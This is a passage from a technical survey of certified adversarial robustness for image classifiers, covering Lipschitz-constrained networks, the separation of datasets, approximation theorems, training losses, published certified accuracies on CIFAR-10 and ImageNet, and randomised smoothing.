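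A network with a lower training loss can have a smaller certified radius. When one wrong class scores well above the others, the cross-entropy loss for an image is about $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the margin. The best loss at a Lipschitz limit of 100 corresponds to a margin of about 18.6 and a radius of $18.6/(100\sqrt2) \approx 0.13$. At a limit of 10, CPL's loss corresponds to a smaller margin, 8.1, but a larger radius, about 0.57. By the same conversion, the sine and cosine network's radius is about 0.006 larger than Sandwich's at a limit of 100, and CPL's is about 0.04 larger than the sine and cosine network's at a limit of 10. These conversions are rough because the published losses are averages over training images. The paper gives no certified accuracy, and every method's ordinary test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79%.

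The penalty also does not strictly enforce the limit. One sine and cosine network finished with a bound of 77.60 against a target of 77.43, so a certificate for that network would have to use 77.60.

The sine and cosine units had a clearer advantage in a second experiment, where Kuang and colleagues trained networks to compress and reconstruct MNIST images under a Lipschitz limit of 1. Networks with these units had 12% to 24% lower training error than principal component analysis, the best linear method. The CPL, SLL and MaxMin networks improved on the linear method by less than 1%, if at all. Each network learned the norm in which the limit applied, so the limit does not directly give a certified ℓ2 radius.

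## What a small Lipschitz constant allows a classifier to do

*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) put the CRA of the best deterministic ℓ2 methods on CIFAR-10 at about 60%, while ordinary networks, which have no useful certificates, classified more than 95% of the images correctly. Later networks trained on extra generated images have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The gap may remain because no function with a small Lipschitz constant can separate the classes much better, or it may come from the layers that enforce the constraint, the training loss or a shortage of data. Several papers argue that the constraint does not reduce accuracy.

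### How far apart differently labelled images are

If two images with different labels are less than $2r$ apart, no classifier can be both correct and robust at radius $r$ on both of them, because the balls of radius $r$ around them overlap. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports the smallest ℓ∞ distance between differently labelled images in each of four datasets. The table gives half of each distance, since balls of any larger radius around the closest pair would overlap. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a subset of the ImageNet classes.

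| Dataset | Half-distance between two training images | Half-distance between a test and a training image | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.369 | 0.406 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.106 | 0.11 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.047 | 0.055 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.09 | 0.112 | 0.005 |

Every half-distance is larger than the usual attack radius. Yang and colleagues excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images, including three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN.

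Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, report that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 in ℓ2 distance from the nearest image with another label. Half of that distance, 2.29, is about 16 times a radius of 36/255 and about five times a radius of 108/255.

### A classifier built from distances

Separated data always allow a robust classifier with a small Lipschitz constant. For two classes with the sets of images $X^+$ and $X^-$, Yang and colleagues use a score that, up to a constant factor, is

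$$f(x) = \tfrac12\big(\mathrm{dist}(x, X^-) - \mathrm{dist}(x, X^+)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{dist}(x, X)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest member of $X$. By the triangle inequality, neither distance can change by more than $x$ moves, so $f$ is 1-Lipschitz. At an image in $X^+$ the second distance is 0 and the first is at least $2r$, so the score is at least $r$ and the certified radius is at least $r$. The argument works in any norm.

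With more classes, the score of class $i$ is $-\mathrm{dist}(x, X_i)$. The correct class's score then exceeds every other score by at least $2r$. Each of these differences has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, so the certified radius is again at least $r$.

Huster and colleagues had earlier built a similar function by placing a cone on each training image, pointing up for one class and down for the other. Their function is zero outside the cones, so it makes no prediction for an image far from all the training data.

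### From known labels to new images

The construction needs the label of every image it certifies. On CIFAR-10, a test image of a dog is at least 0.22 from every training image of a cat, but its nearest training image could be a cat, and the distance-based classifier would then get it wrong. Huster and colleagues concede that their function probably generalises poorly. Yang and colleagues note that their theorem is about all the images a class could contain, but that they measured only samples.

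The argument would work equally well with shuffled labels, provided that no two images were identical or nearly so. Separation therefore shows that a classifier with a small Lipschitz constant can fit the data, but it gives no reason to expect the classifier to be right about new images.

Tsipras and co-workers (2019) constructed a distribution on which every highly accurate classifier has low accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. Most of its features follow Gaussian distributions with different means for the two classes. Gaussians overlap everywhere, so the classes are not separated and the example does not contradict the theorem. It shows that robustness can require giving up accuracy when the classes are not separated. For the standard datasets, Yang and colleagues cite separate estimates that the smallest robust error any classifier could achieve on the test data is zero at the usual radii.

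The papers also disagree about what goes wrong in practice. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy in networks trained against attacks, and blame poor generalisation. Huster and colleagues penalised the product bound of an MNIST network with 500 hidden ReLU units. Strengthening the penalty enlarged the certified radii at first but eventually only reduced accuracy. The same happened on the training images, which indicates underfitting. The two groups used different training methods, so both could be right about their own networks.

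### Why reversing the slope is expensive for ReLU layers

Huster and colleagues explain the underfitting by a limit on how much the slope of a ReLU network can vary. For a function of one variable, this variation is the sum of the sizes of all the changes in slope along the line, plus the absolute slopes at the two ends. A straight line of slope 1 has a total of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The function $|x|$, whose slope changes from −1 to 1, has a total of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

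They prove that a ReLU never increases this total and that a linear layer multiplies it by at most the layer's ℓ∞ norm. A network with a product bound of $k$ in that norm therefore has a total of at most $2k$. Representing $|x|$ requires a product bound of at least 2 at any depth, although the true constant is 1. A zigzag with slopes of 1 and −1 and nine corners has a total of 20, so a network that represents it needs a product bound of at least 10, and the certified radii are at most a tenth of what the true constant of 1 would give.

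Huster and colleagues extend the limit to ℓ2 by stating that the spectral norm never exceeds the ℓ∞ norm. This is false, because the column $(1, 1)^\top$ has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and a spectral norm of √2. ReLU layers with spectral norms of at most 1 still cannot represent $|x|$ exactly, by the theorem of Anil and colleagues on preserving the gradient norm, described in the previous section.

Functions whose slope never changes sign can escape the problem. The one-dimensional network of the earlier sections has a product bound of 2 as written, but

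$$f(x) = \tfrac12 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)\big)$$

is the same function. Every weight is now 1 or −1, so the product bound is 1 and exact.

The limit comes from bounding each layer separately, not from the ReLU alone. *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (2020) proves that $L$-Lipschitz networks with one hidden layer, including ReLU networks, can approximate any $L$-Lipschitz function on a bounded set. The theorem bounds only the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, not that of each layer. A certificate for such a network would need its true constant, which is NP-hard to compute in general.

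### Networks that can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function

A network with a Lipschitz constraint on each layer can still approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed and bounded set to any accuracy, if the network can compute maxima and minima. Anil and colleagues prove this with a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem.

1. For any two points, a linear function with slope at most 1 can match $h$ at both.
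2. Fix one point $x$ and take the minimum of such functions over enough partner points. The result equals $h$ at $x$ and nowhere exceeds $h$ by more than a chosen error.
3. Take the maximum of these minima over enough points $x$. The result is within the chosen error of $h$ everywhere.

A GroupSort network computes the maximum of two smaller networks by running them side by side and sorting their outputs. In the proof, each row of the first weight matrix has ℓ2 norm at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of every later matrix add up to at most 1, so the whole network is 1-Lipschitz for ℓ2 perturbations.

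Most certified networks limit spectral norms instead, and the proof does not apply to them because stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1 vertically can produce a matrix of norm √2. Anil and colleagues left this case open, although in experiments they found no Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate. Network size still matters. When the target was a cone in 512 dimensions, MaxMin networks reached 72% of the best possible objective with three layers and 88% with seven.

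Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, prove that residual ReLU networks can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. Their blocks have the form of the convex potential layers described earlier. With $W = (-1, 1)/\sqrt2$, the block

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - 2W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$$

turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(\max(x_1,x_2), \min(x_1,x_2))$. For the input (1, 3), $Wx$ is √2, and the block adds 2 to the first value and subtracts 2 from the second, which gives (3, 1). The residual connection thus lets ReLUs sort.

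The first of their two theorems leaves the initial linear map unconstrained and requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz. Brau and colleagues cite this theorem as evidence that residual layers such as CPL are expressive enough. But Murari and colleagues caution that it does not cover published networks, which also limit the initial map to norm 1.

The second theorem uses explicit constraints throughout and a fixed width of $d + 3$, which is 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image. The network uses $d$ units to carry the input forward and the other three to compute one linear piece at a time and update a running minimum and maximum. This construction reproduces any piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function exactly, but its depth grows with the number of pieces.

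These theorems cover functions with one output, but a ten-class classifier has ten. Brau and colleagues describe the general case of several outputs as unknown, though Anil and colleagues cover the special case where both inputs and outputs use the ℓ∞ norm. Murari and colleagues can approximate 1-Lipschitz functions with several outputs, but the networks they use need not be 1-Lipschitz.

The argument from separated data holds despite the open case. A classifier can use ten single-output networks, each approximating the distance to one class. If each network is 1-Lipschitz and within $\eta$ of the true distance, the correct class leads by at least $2r - 2\eta$. This lead has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, so the certified radius is at least $r - \eta$.

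### Corners in the decision boundary

Leino shows that a Lipschitz certificate for a piecewise linear network, such as a ReLU or MaxMin network, can never match the true distance to the decision boundary everywhere around a corner, even when the Lipschitz constant is exact. In these networks, the points where the score equals a given value form flat pieces, but the points at a fixed ℓ2 distance from a corner lie on a curve.

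His example is the score $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which is negative only when both inputs are negative. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and a MaxMin network with two hidden units computes it with an exact product bound. At (1, 1) the certified radius is 1, but the nearest boundary point, the origin, is √2 away. With $d$ inputs the distance from $(1, \dots, 1)$ is $\sqrt d$, so the tightness is $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.018 for 3,072 inputs.

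Robust points without a certificate are common in high dimensions. Leino considers a cube with sides of length ε that touches the corner and contains only points the method cannot certify at radius ε. In two dimensions, 79% of the cube is within ε of the boundary, but in ten dimensions only 0.25% is, so almost every point in the cube is robust but uncertified.

More linear pieces can round off the corner. Leino trained networks on two-dimensional data placed exactly ε from a boundary with a right-angled corner. Two hidden units were enough to represent the boundary, 20 gave better certificates, and certifying nearly all the points took 200. The smaller networks learned a blunter corner, so the problem can appear as lower accuracy instead of missing certificates. He also warns that training rounds off corners only near training images, so test images near other corners may remain uncertified.

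The factor of 100 may say more about this demanding test than about image classifiers. The score

$$\max\!\big(x_1,\; x_2,\; (x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2\big)$$

has the same boundary and the same constant, and its one extra piece raises the worst tightness from 71% to 92%. Applying this function to pairs of inputs, then to pairs of the results, handles 3,072 inputs in 12 levels and keeps the tightness above 38%. Depth therefore makes a single corner of this kind affordable, though a real boundary may have many. The separation of real images also leaves more slack than Leino's data, which needed almost exact certificates.

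As a remedy, Leino proposes an activation function that is smooth and preserves the gradient norm. Exact certificates are possible when functions are not restricted to being piecewise linear. The signed distance function was an earlier example for two classes, and Leino proves the result for any number of classes. The sine and cosine units from the previous section are one smooth candidate.

### How the training loss limits accuracy

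*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) argues that 1-Lipschitz classifiers are no less expressive than ordinary ones. Dividing all the scores of a network with a finite Lipschitz constant $L$ by $L$ makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. The constraint therefore doesn't rule out any decision boundary that an ordinary network can produce.

A small Lipschitz constant changes the size of the scores, which affects the training loss. Cross-entropy multiplies the scores by a number τ, which this work calls the temperature and most software sets to 1. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot reduce the loss by making its scores larger, as an ordinary network can. If τ is small, the loss is almost linear in the scores, so large scores on most examples reduce it more than correct predictions on a few.

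Suppose that class A has 90% of its examples at $x = 0$ and 10% at 3, while class B has 10% at 2 and 90% at 5. A positive score predicts A and a negative score predicts B. The 1-Lipschitz score $1 - x$ misclassifies only the A examples at 3. If the size of each score counts as positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong, the average is 0.7 for A and 3.7 for B, a total of 4.4. A 1-Lipschitz score that classifies everything correctly must change sign three times, and its total cannot exceed 3.6. A linear loss is therefore lower for the classifier with errors. A hinge loss with margin 0.5 does not fall further once a correct score reaches 0.5 in size. It is zero only if every example is classified correctly, and some 1-Lipschitz scores do reach zero loss.

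Béthune and colleagues prove that the best solution under the linear loss can have an error rate arbitrarily close to 50%, even when the two classes do not overlap. After adjusting the loss, they trained a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network to 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another network reached 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which confirms that the constraint does not prevent a network from memorising.

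The 88.2% is ordinary accuracy, not CRA. In the same experiments, settings that raised accuracy reduced robustness, so the result does not show that one network can be both this accurate and robust. Béthune and colleagues attribute part of this trade-off to generalisation. They prove that for 1-Lipschitz classifiers with a fixed margin, a finite number of examples guarantees good test accuracy, whatever the size of the network.

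That guarantee is too weak to be useful for images. It depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1 and a margin of 1, the formula gives a VC dimension above $10^{2000}$. The Lipschitz constraint is thus loose enough to allow accurate, robust classifiers, but also an enormous number that fit the training images and fail on new ones.

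### Attention and transformers

For transformers, the difficulty starts with the Lipschitz constant itself. Self-attention replaces each item in a sequence, called a token, with a weighted average of all the tokens. For a sequence with one token per row of $x$, the operation is

$$\mathrm{Att}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x W_Q W_K^\top x^\top}{\sqrt d}\right) x W_V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a token and the softmax turns each row of products into positive weights that add up to 1. The input sets the weights and also supplies the values to be averaged, so moving one token can shift weight between values that are arbitrarily far apart.

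Three tokens that are single numbers, 0, $t$ and $-t$, show the effect when all the weight matrices equal 1. The first token's products with the others are all 0, so each token gets weight 1/3 and the output is 0. If the first token increases slightly, weight moves from $-t$ to $t$. The output then changes at the rate

$$\frac{2t^2 + 1}{3},$$

which is 1 for $t = 1$, 67 for $t = 10$ and 6,667 for $t = 100$. No finite number bounds the Jacobian over all inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved this for dot-product attention in every ℓp norm, as Brau and colleagues report. On a bounded set of inputs the constant is finite, but it can grow with the square of the token size.

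Kim and co-workers replaced the product of two tokens with their negative squared distance, $-\|x_i W_Q - x_j W_K\|^2$. With this change, the distant tokens in the example get weights close to 0, and for $t = 10$ the rate of change falls from 67 to about 1. This form of attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound loosens as the sequence gets longer. Dasoulas and co-workers (2021) kept the products and rescaled them during training.

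Layer normalisation, like attention, is an obstacle to a small Lipschitz constant. It divides each token by the spread of its values, so it can amplify a change without limit as that spread approaches zero. LipsFormer (Qi et al., 2023) replaces layer normalisation with a step that only centres the values, uses scaled cosine similarity instead of the dot product, and puts weights on the residual connections.

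Brau and colleagues (2026) know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz transformers more useful for stabilising training than for certification. LipNeXt, the billion-parameter network from the previous section, avoids the problem by using fixed shifts instead of attention to move information between pixels.

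## Training for large certified radii, and the accuracy reached

A 1-Lipschitz network with tiny margins gives valid certificates, but they protect only against very small perturbations. The margin must exceed $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ to certify an ℓ2 radius of ε, which is about 0.20 for a radius of 36/255, 0.60 for 108/255 and 1.41 for 1. The network can reach a large margin only at inputs far from the decision boundary.

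If two images with different labels are a distance $d$ apart, the lead of one class over the other can change by at most $\sqrt2\,d$ between them. Their margins therefore add up to at most $\sqrt2\,d$, so raising one can limit the other. Brau and colleagues describe training losses as policies for allocating this fixed budget of margin.

### Hinge loss and offset cross-entropy

Let $M$ be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so that $M$ is negative for a misclassified image. The hinge loss is

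$$\max\big(0,\; \sqrt2\,L\varepsilon - M\big).$$

With $L = 1$ and a target radius of 36/255, an image with a margin of 0.1 has a loss of 0.1, and a misclassified image with $M = -1$ has a loss of 1.2. The loss is zero once an image's certified radius reaches the target.

Tsuzuku and colleagues used a smooth relative of the hinge, which Prach and Lampert extended with a temperature in their 2022 paper on AOL layers. It subtracts an offset $m$ from the correct class's score, divides all the scores by the temperature $t$, and applies cross-entropy:

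$$t \cdot \mathrm{CrossEntropy}\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{F(x) - m\,e_y}{t}\Big),\, y\Big),$$

where the vector $e_y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A typical offset is $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$, the margin that the target radius requires.

With two classes, the loss simplifies to $t\log(1 + e^{(m-M)/t})$, which approaches the hinge loss as $t$ approaches zero. Its slope gives the reduction in loss per unit of extra margin, shown here for an offset of 0.2.

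| Margin | $t = 0.05$ | $t = 0.25$ | $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (misclassified) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 (certified at 36/255) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 (certified at 108/255) | 0.0003 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| 1.41 (certified at 1) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

At a temperature of $t = 0.05$, training concentrates on images that lack a certificate at the target radius. At $t = 1$, extra margin for an image already certified at 108/255 reduces the loss about half as much as extra margin for a misclassified one. Training may then give up accuracy on a few hard images to enlarge the margins of many easy ones, as Béthune and colleagues showed. Their temperature multiplies the scores, so a large $t$ here corresponds to a small value of theirs.

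### Clean accuracy against certified accuracy

Dividing the scores by $t$ divides the Lipschitz constant by $t$, so a 1-Lipschitz network with a temperature of 1/4 is equivalent to a 4-Lipschitz network with a temperature of 1. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) used this equivalence to study the trade-off by varying only the Lipschitz constant $L$. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several fixed values of $L$.

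| Lipschitz constant | Equivalent temperature | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 1/4 | 78.2% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 1/16 | 85.5% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 1/32 | 86.7% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 1/128 | 88.6% | 0.8% |

Clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test images that the network labels correctly, rises with $L$. CRA peaks at $L = 4$ and then falls sharply, because a certificate at $L = 128$ needs a margin of 25.6. CRA is lower at $L = 1$ because the network labels too few images correctly, although it certifies most of those.

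Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures work better for larger radii but reduce clean accuracy more. The AOL network fits this pattern. It classifies 71.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and certifies 49.0% at a radius of 108/255, compared with 85.0% and 43.3% for the largest LipNeXt trained without extra images. The two networks also have different layers, so temperature may explain only part of the difference.

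Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained the same architecture with two different losses to isolate the effect of the loss. One loss gave a clean accuracy of 93.2%, and the other gave a CRA of 61.7% at 36/255.

LiST, the method of Chiron and colleagues, chooses $L$ automatically by calibrating the network, so that predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are correct 80% of the time. After each epoch, LiST finds the divisor $T$ for the scores that would best calibrate the network on held-out images, then replaces $L$ with $L/T$. If the network is overconfident and $T = 1.25$, $L$ falls from 40 to 32. On CIFAR-10, $L$ settled near 34.7, with a spread of less than 3% across starting values from 0.01 to 10.

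The resulting network was well calibrated, with an average gap of 0.8 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, but its CRA was only 34.5%. They also report a CRA of 25.8% for the same constant and training set, a difference much larger than the reported spread of 1.8 points. Choosing the setting by calibration alone therefore gives poor certified accuracy. Adding an offset of 3 raised the CRA to 63.1% and reduced clean accuracy to 76.9%. Both figures are close to those for $L = 4$, but the calibration gap was 1.2 points instead of 13.5.

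### Putting the certificate into the class scores

GloRo's extra class, written ⊥, stands for abstention. If $j$ is the predicted class and $K_{ji}$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of its lead over class $i$, the score of ⊥ is

$$F_\perp(x) = \max_{i \ne j}\big\{F_i(x) + \varepsilon K_{ji}\big\}.$$

The score of the abstain output, ⊥, is the highest that any rival could reach relative to the predicted class within ε. Suppose that a 1-Lipschitz network gives cat a score of 1.0, dog 0.9 and truck 0.2. With ε = 36/255, each rival can gain 0.2 on cat, so dog could reach 1.1. ⊥ therefore scores 1.1, which is higher than cat's 1.0, and the network abstains. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the outputs, including ⊥.

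The abstention score depends only on the closest rival, which can change during training. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, found that in the first 100 epochs on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the closest rival changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Training against one rival could therefore undo progress against another.

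Their loss, EMMA, raises every rival's score at once. For the correct class $y$ it is

$$-\log \frac{e^{F_y(x)}}{\sum_i e^{F_i(x) + \tilde\varepsilon_i K_{yi}}}, \qquad \tilde\varepsilon_i = \min\Big\{\varepsilon,\; \max\Big(0, \frac{F_y(x) - F_i(x)}{K_{yi}}\Big)\Big\},$$

with $\tilde\varepsilon_y = 0$. The radius demanded against each rival is the radius already certified against it, up to ε. In the example, EMMA raises dog by 0.1, so that it ties with cat, and raises truck by the full 0.2. If dog outscored cat, its offset would be zero, and the loss would first reward getting the label right. The program treats $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ as a constant when it computes gradients, since otherwise dog's raised score would simply equal cat's and dog's own score would cancel out.

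Replacing an earlier GloRo loss with EMMA raised the CRA of a LiResNet by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on TinyImageNet. The gain grew with the number of classes, as the explanation predicts. On CIFAR-10, the architecture made a larger difference than the loss. With 12 blocks and EMMA loss, a plain convolutional network reached 59.2% CRA, a conventional residual network 60.0% and a LiResNet 66.3%.

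BRONet, the network built from BRO layers, uses a logit-annealing loss. Brau and colleagues explain that the loss reduces the reward for extra margin on images already well above the target. Training can then use the network's limited capacity on images still below it.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table shows how certified accuracy has risen since 2021. The radius is 36/255 except in the last two rows, where it is 1. Most of the numbers come from the LipNeXt paper by Hu and colleagues, who took the results for BRONet and other competing methods from earlier work.

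| Test set | Network | Year | Parameters | Clean accuracy | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley | 2021 | 21M | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SOC | 2021 | 27M | 76.3% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 2022 | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CPL | 2022 | 236M | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL | 2023 | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 2023 | 49M | 81.3% | 66.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 2025 | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% |
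| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, generated images added | LiResNet | 2023 | 49M | 82.1% | 70.1% |
| CIFAR-10, generated images added | BRO layers | 2025 | 68M | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, generated images added | LipNeXt | 2026 | 512M | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 2023 | 86M | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 2025 | 86M | 49.3% | 37.6% |
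| ImageNet, generated images added | BRONet | 2025 | 86M | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2026 | 2B | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, radius 1 | LiResNet | 2023 | 51M | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet, radius 1 | LipNeXt | 2026 | 2B | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Some published figures differ between papers. Hu, Zou and colleagues report a CRA of 65.8% for SLL, a percentage point higher than in the LipNeXt paper. They also report 86 million parameters for their ImageNet network, while the LipNeXt paper lists it at 51 million.

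Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from classifying more images correctly. The Cayley network certified 82% of the images it classified correctly, and the largest LipNeXt certifies 88%. If that share had stayed at 82%, the rise in clean accuracy would still have lifted CRA from 61.4% to about 76%, an increase equal to roughly three quarters of the total gain.

At a radius of 36/255, the 64-million-parameter LipNeXt leads BRONet by 0.6 points, which is close to the sampling error on 10,000 test images. Its lead is clearer at 108/255, where it reaches 45.9% against BRONet's 42.5%.

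The two LipNeXt results on ImageNet come from separately trained networks, because Hu and colleagues set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. Training for a radius of 1 reduced clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%. Even then, just over half of the correctly classified images are certified at that radius.

### What larger networks contributed

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of model size on a 400-class subset of ImageNet at a radius of 1. Widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels, which multiplies its parameters by 16, raised CRA from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 8 to 64 layers at a width of 2,048 raised CRA from 22.4% to 26.9%, but 128 layers gave no further gain.

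On CIFAR-10 without extra images, a larger network helps only at small radii. Increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its CRA from 71.2% to 73.2% at 36/255 but lowered it from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. Above 256 million, clean accuracy kept rising while CRA fell, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters improved CRA at all three radii, by 2.5 points at 36/255.

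### What more training images contributed

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, trained diffusion models on each dataset's training images and used them to generate more images. They discarded the 20% of generated images for which an ordinary classifier had the least confidence in the label. On CIFAR-10, their network reached a CRA of 69.2% when trained on only real images, 75.4% on only generated ones, and 78.1% on three generated images for every real one.

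Changes to the network gave a smaller but substantial gain. A LiResNet that already used some generated images had a CRA of 70.0%. Adding eight dense layers raised this by 3.4 points, making those layers orthogonal added 2.2, and better use of generated images added 2.5.

Hu, Leino and colleagues suggest that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. In their view, a Lipschitz network uses much of its capacity to memorise outliers and images close to the decision boundary, and easier images leave more of that capacity for learning a robust boundary. This explanation depends on capacity being scarce.

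Prach and Lampert argue that the number of images is the main limit on CRA. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with proportionally more epochs for smaller subsets to keep the computation equal. Each doubling of the training set raised CRA at 36/255 by about 5 percentage points. More computation on the same images helped much less. At that rate, raising CRA from 61.7% to 90% would take about six doublings of the training set, or 3.2 million images, but the gains should shrink as CRA approaches 100%.

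The rule assumes that the balance between accuracy and robustness stays the same. When Chiron and colleagues cut LiST's training set from 50,000 to 10,000 images, CRA rose from 25.8% to 37.6%, because the calibrated Lipschitz constant fell from 34.7 to 15.7.

Prach and Lampert also construct a problem in which robustness requires exponentially more data than accuracy. Each input has many features equal to 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination. One further feature is tiny, but its sign gives the label. An ordinary classifier can use that sign, but a small perturbation erases it, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule instead. With 22 large features, a training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of the roughly 4.2 million combinations, so no learning method can average more than 50.6% robust accuracy over all possible rules.

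CIFAR-10 shares some of this structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, which left about 2% of the variance. A standard network still reached about 85% test accuracy on what remained. The information that generalises well therefore includes directions in which the images vary too little for a robust classifier to use.

They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network that had almost perfect CRA on the CIFAR-10 training set, even at a radius of 1, but performed much worse on test images. Such networks can therefore have enough capacity for 50,000 images, though they may not have enough for the larger, varied sets used in the best results. LipNeXt improved when it grew from 256 to 512 million parameters, which suggests that more capacity is useful once more images are available.

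The ImageNet results also show that training data can matter a lot. Adding generated images raised BRONet's CRA from 37.6% to 40.7% with 86 million parameters. LipNeXt, which did not use generated images, needed one billion parameters to reach 40.3% and two billion to reach 41.2%.

### Randomised smoothing as a Lipschitz certificate

Randomised smoothing obtains a Lipschitz bound by adding noise to the input, and it works with any base network. Let $p_i(x)$ be the probability that the base classifier predicts class $i$ when Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every value of the input $x$. The smoothed classifier predicts the class with the highest $p_i(x)$.

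Let $\Psi$ be the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function, and define the score $G_i(x) = \Psi^{-1}(p_i(x))$. Brau and colleagues cite a result by Salman and co-workers (2019) that each $G_i$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$. A linear classifier that predicts class A when $w \cdot x > 0$, with $\|w\|_2 = 1$, reaches this limit, because $p_A(x) = \Psi(w \cdot x/\sigma)$ and therefore $G_A(x) = w \cdot x/\sigma$, which has slope $1/\sigma$.

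The lead of the top class A over the runner-up B can therefore shrink by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit of distance. Dividing the lead by this rate gives the certified radius:

$$r = \frac{G_A(x) - G_B(x)}{2/\sigma} = \frac\sigma2\Big(\Psi^{-1}(p_A) - \Psi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Cohen and co-workers proposed this radius in 2019. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, it is 0.32. For the linear classifier, it equals $w \cdot x$, the exact distance to the boundary.

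The formula needs the true probabilities, but a program can only estimate them by sampling, so it replaces $p_A$ with a lower confidence bound and $p_B$ with one minus that bound. The bound on $p_A$ is highest when all $n$ noisy copies get the same label, and it then equals $\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. For 100,000 copies and an error rate of 0.1%, this is 0.99993, which limits the radius to $3.8\sigma$. With 1,000 copies the limit is $2.5\sigma$. Certifying a radius of 1 from 100,000 copies requires $\sigma$ to be at least 0.26, and the base network has to classify images with that much noise.

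A smoothing certificate can be false because the sample may be unrepresentative. Hu, Zou and colleagues consider even a 0.1% error rate unacceptable for some security and financial uses. They also say that the number of samples needed grows exponentially as the permitted error rate falls, but the formula above gives only logarithmic growth. Reducing the error rate from 0.1% to 0.0001% would only double the number of samples needed for the same bound.

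Smoothing typically evaluates the base network 100,000 times to certify one image, while a Lipschitz certificate needs only one evaluation. Hu, Zou and colleagues certified all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Lipschitz certificates in less than a minute. Repeating that computation 100,000 times could take up to 69 days.

Smoothing gives higher certified accuracy in return. Hu, Leino and colleagues compared their Lipschitz network, trained with generated images, to published smoothing results on CIFAR-10. Both approaches use different models for different radii.

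| ℓ2 radius | Smoothing, 2019 | Best smoothing result | Lipschitz network | Clean accuracy of the Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61.0% | 79.3% | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| 0.5 | 43.0% | 65.5% | 52.2% | 74.3% |
| 0.75 | 32.0% | 51.9% | 41.7% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 39.8% | 35.1% | 68.1% |

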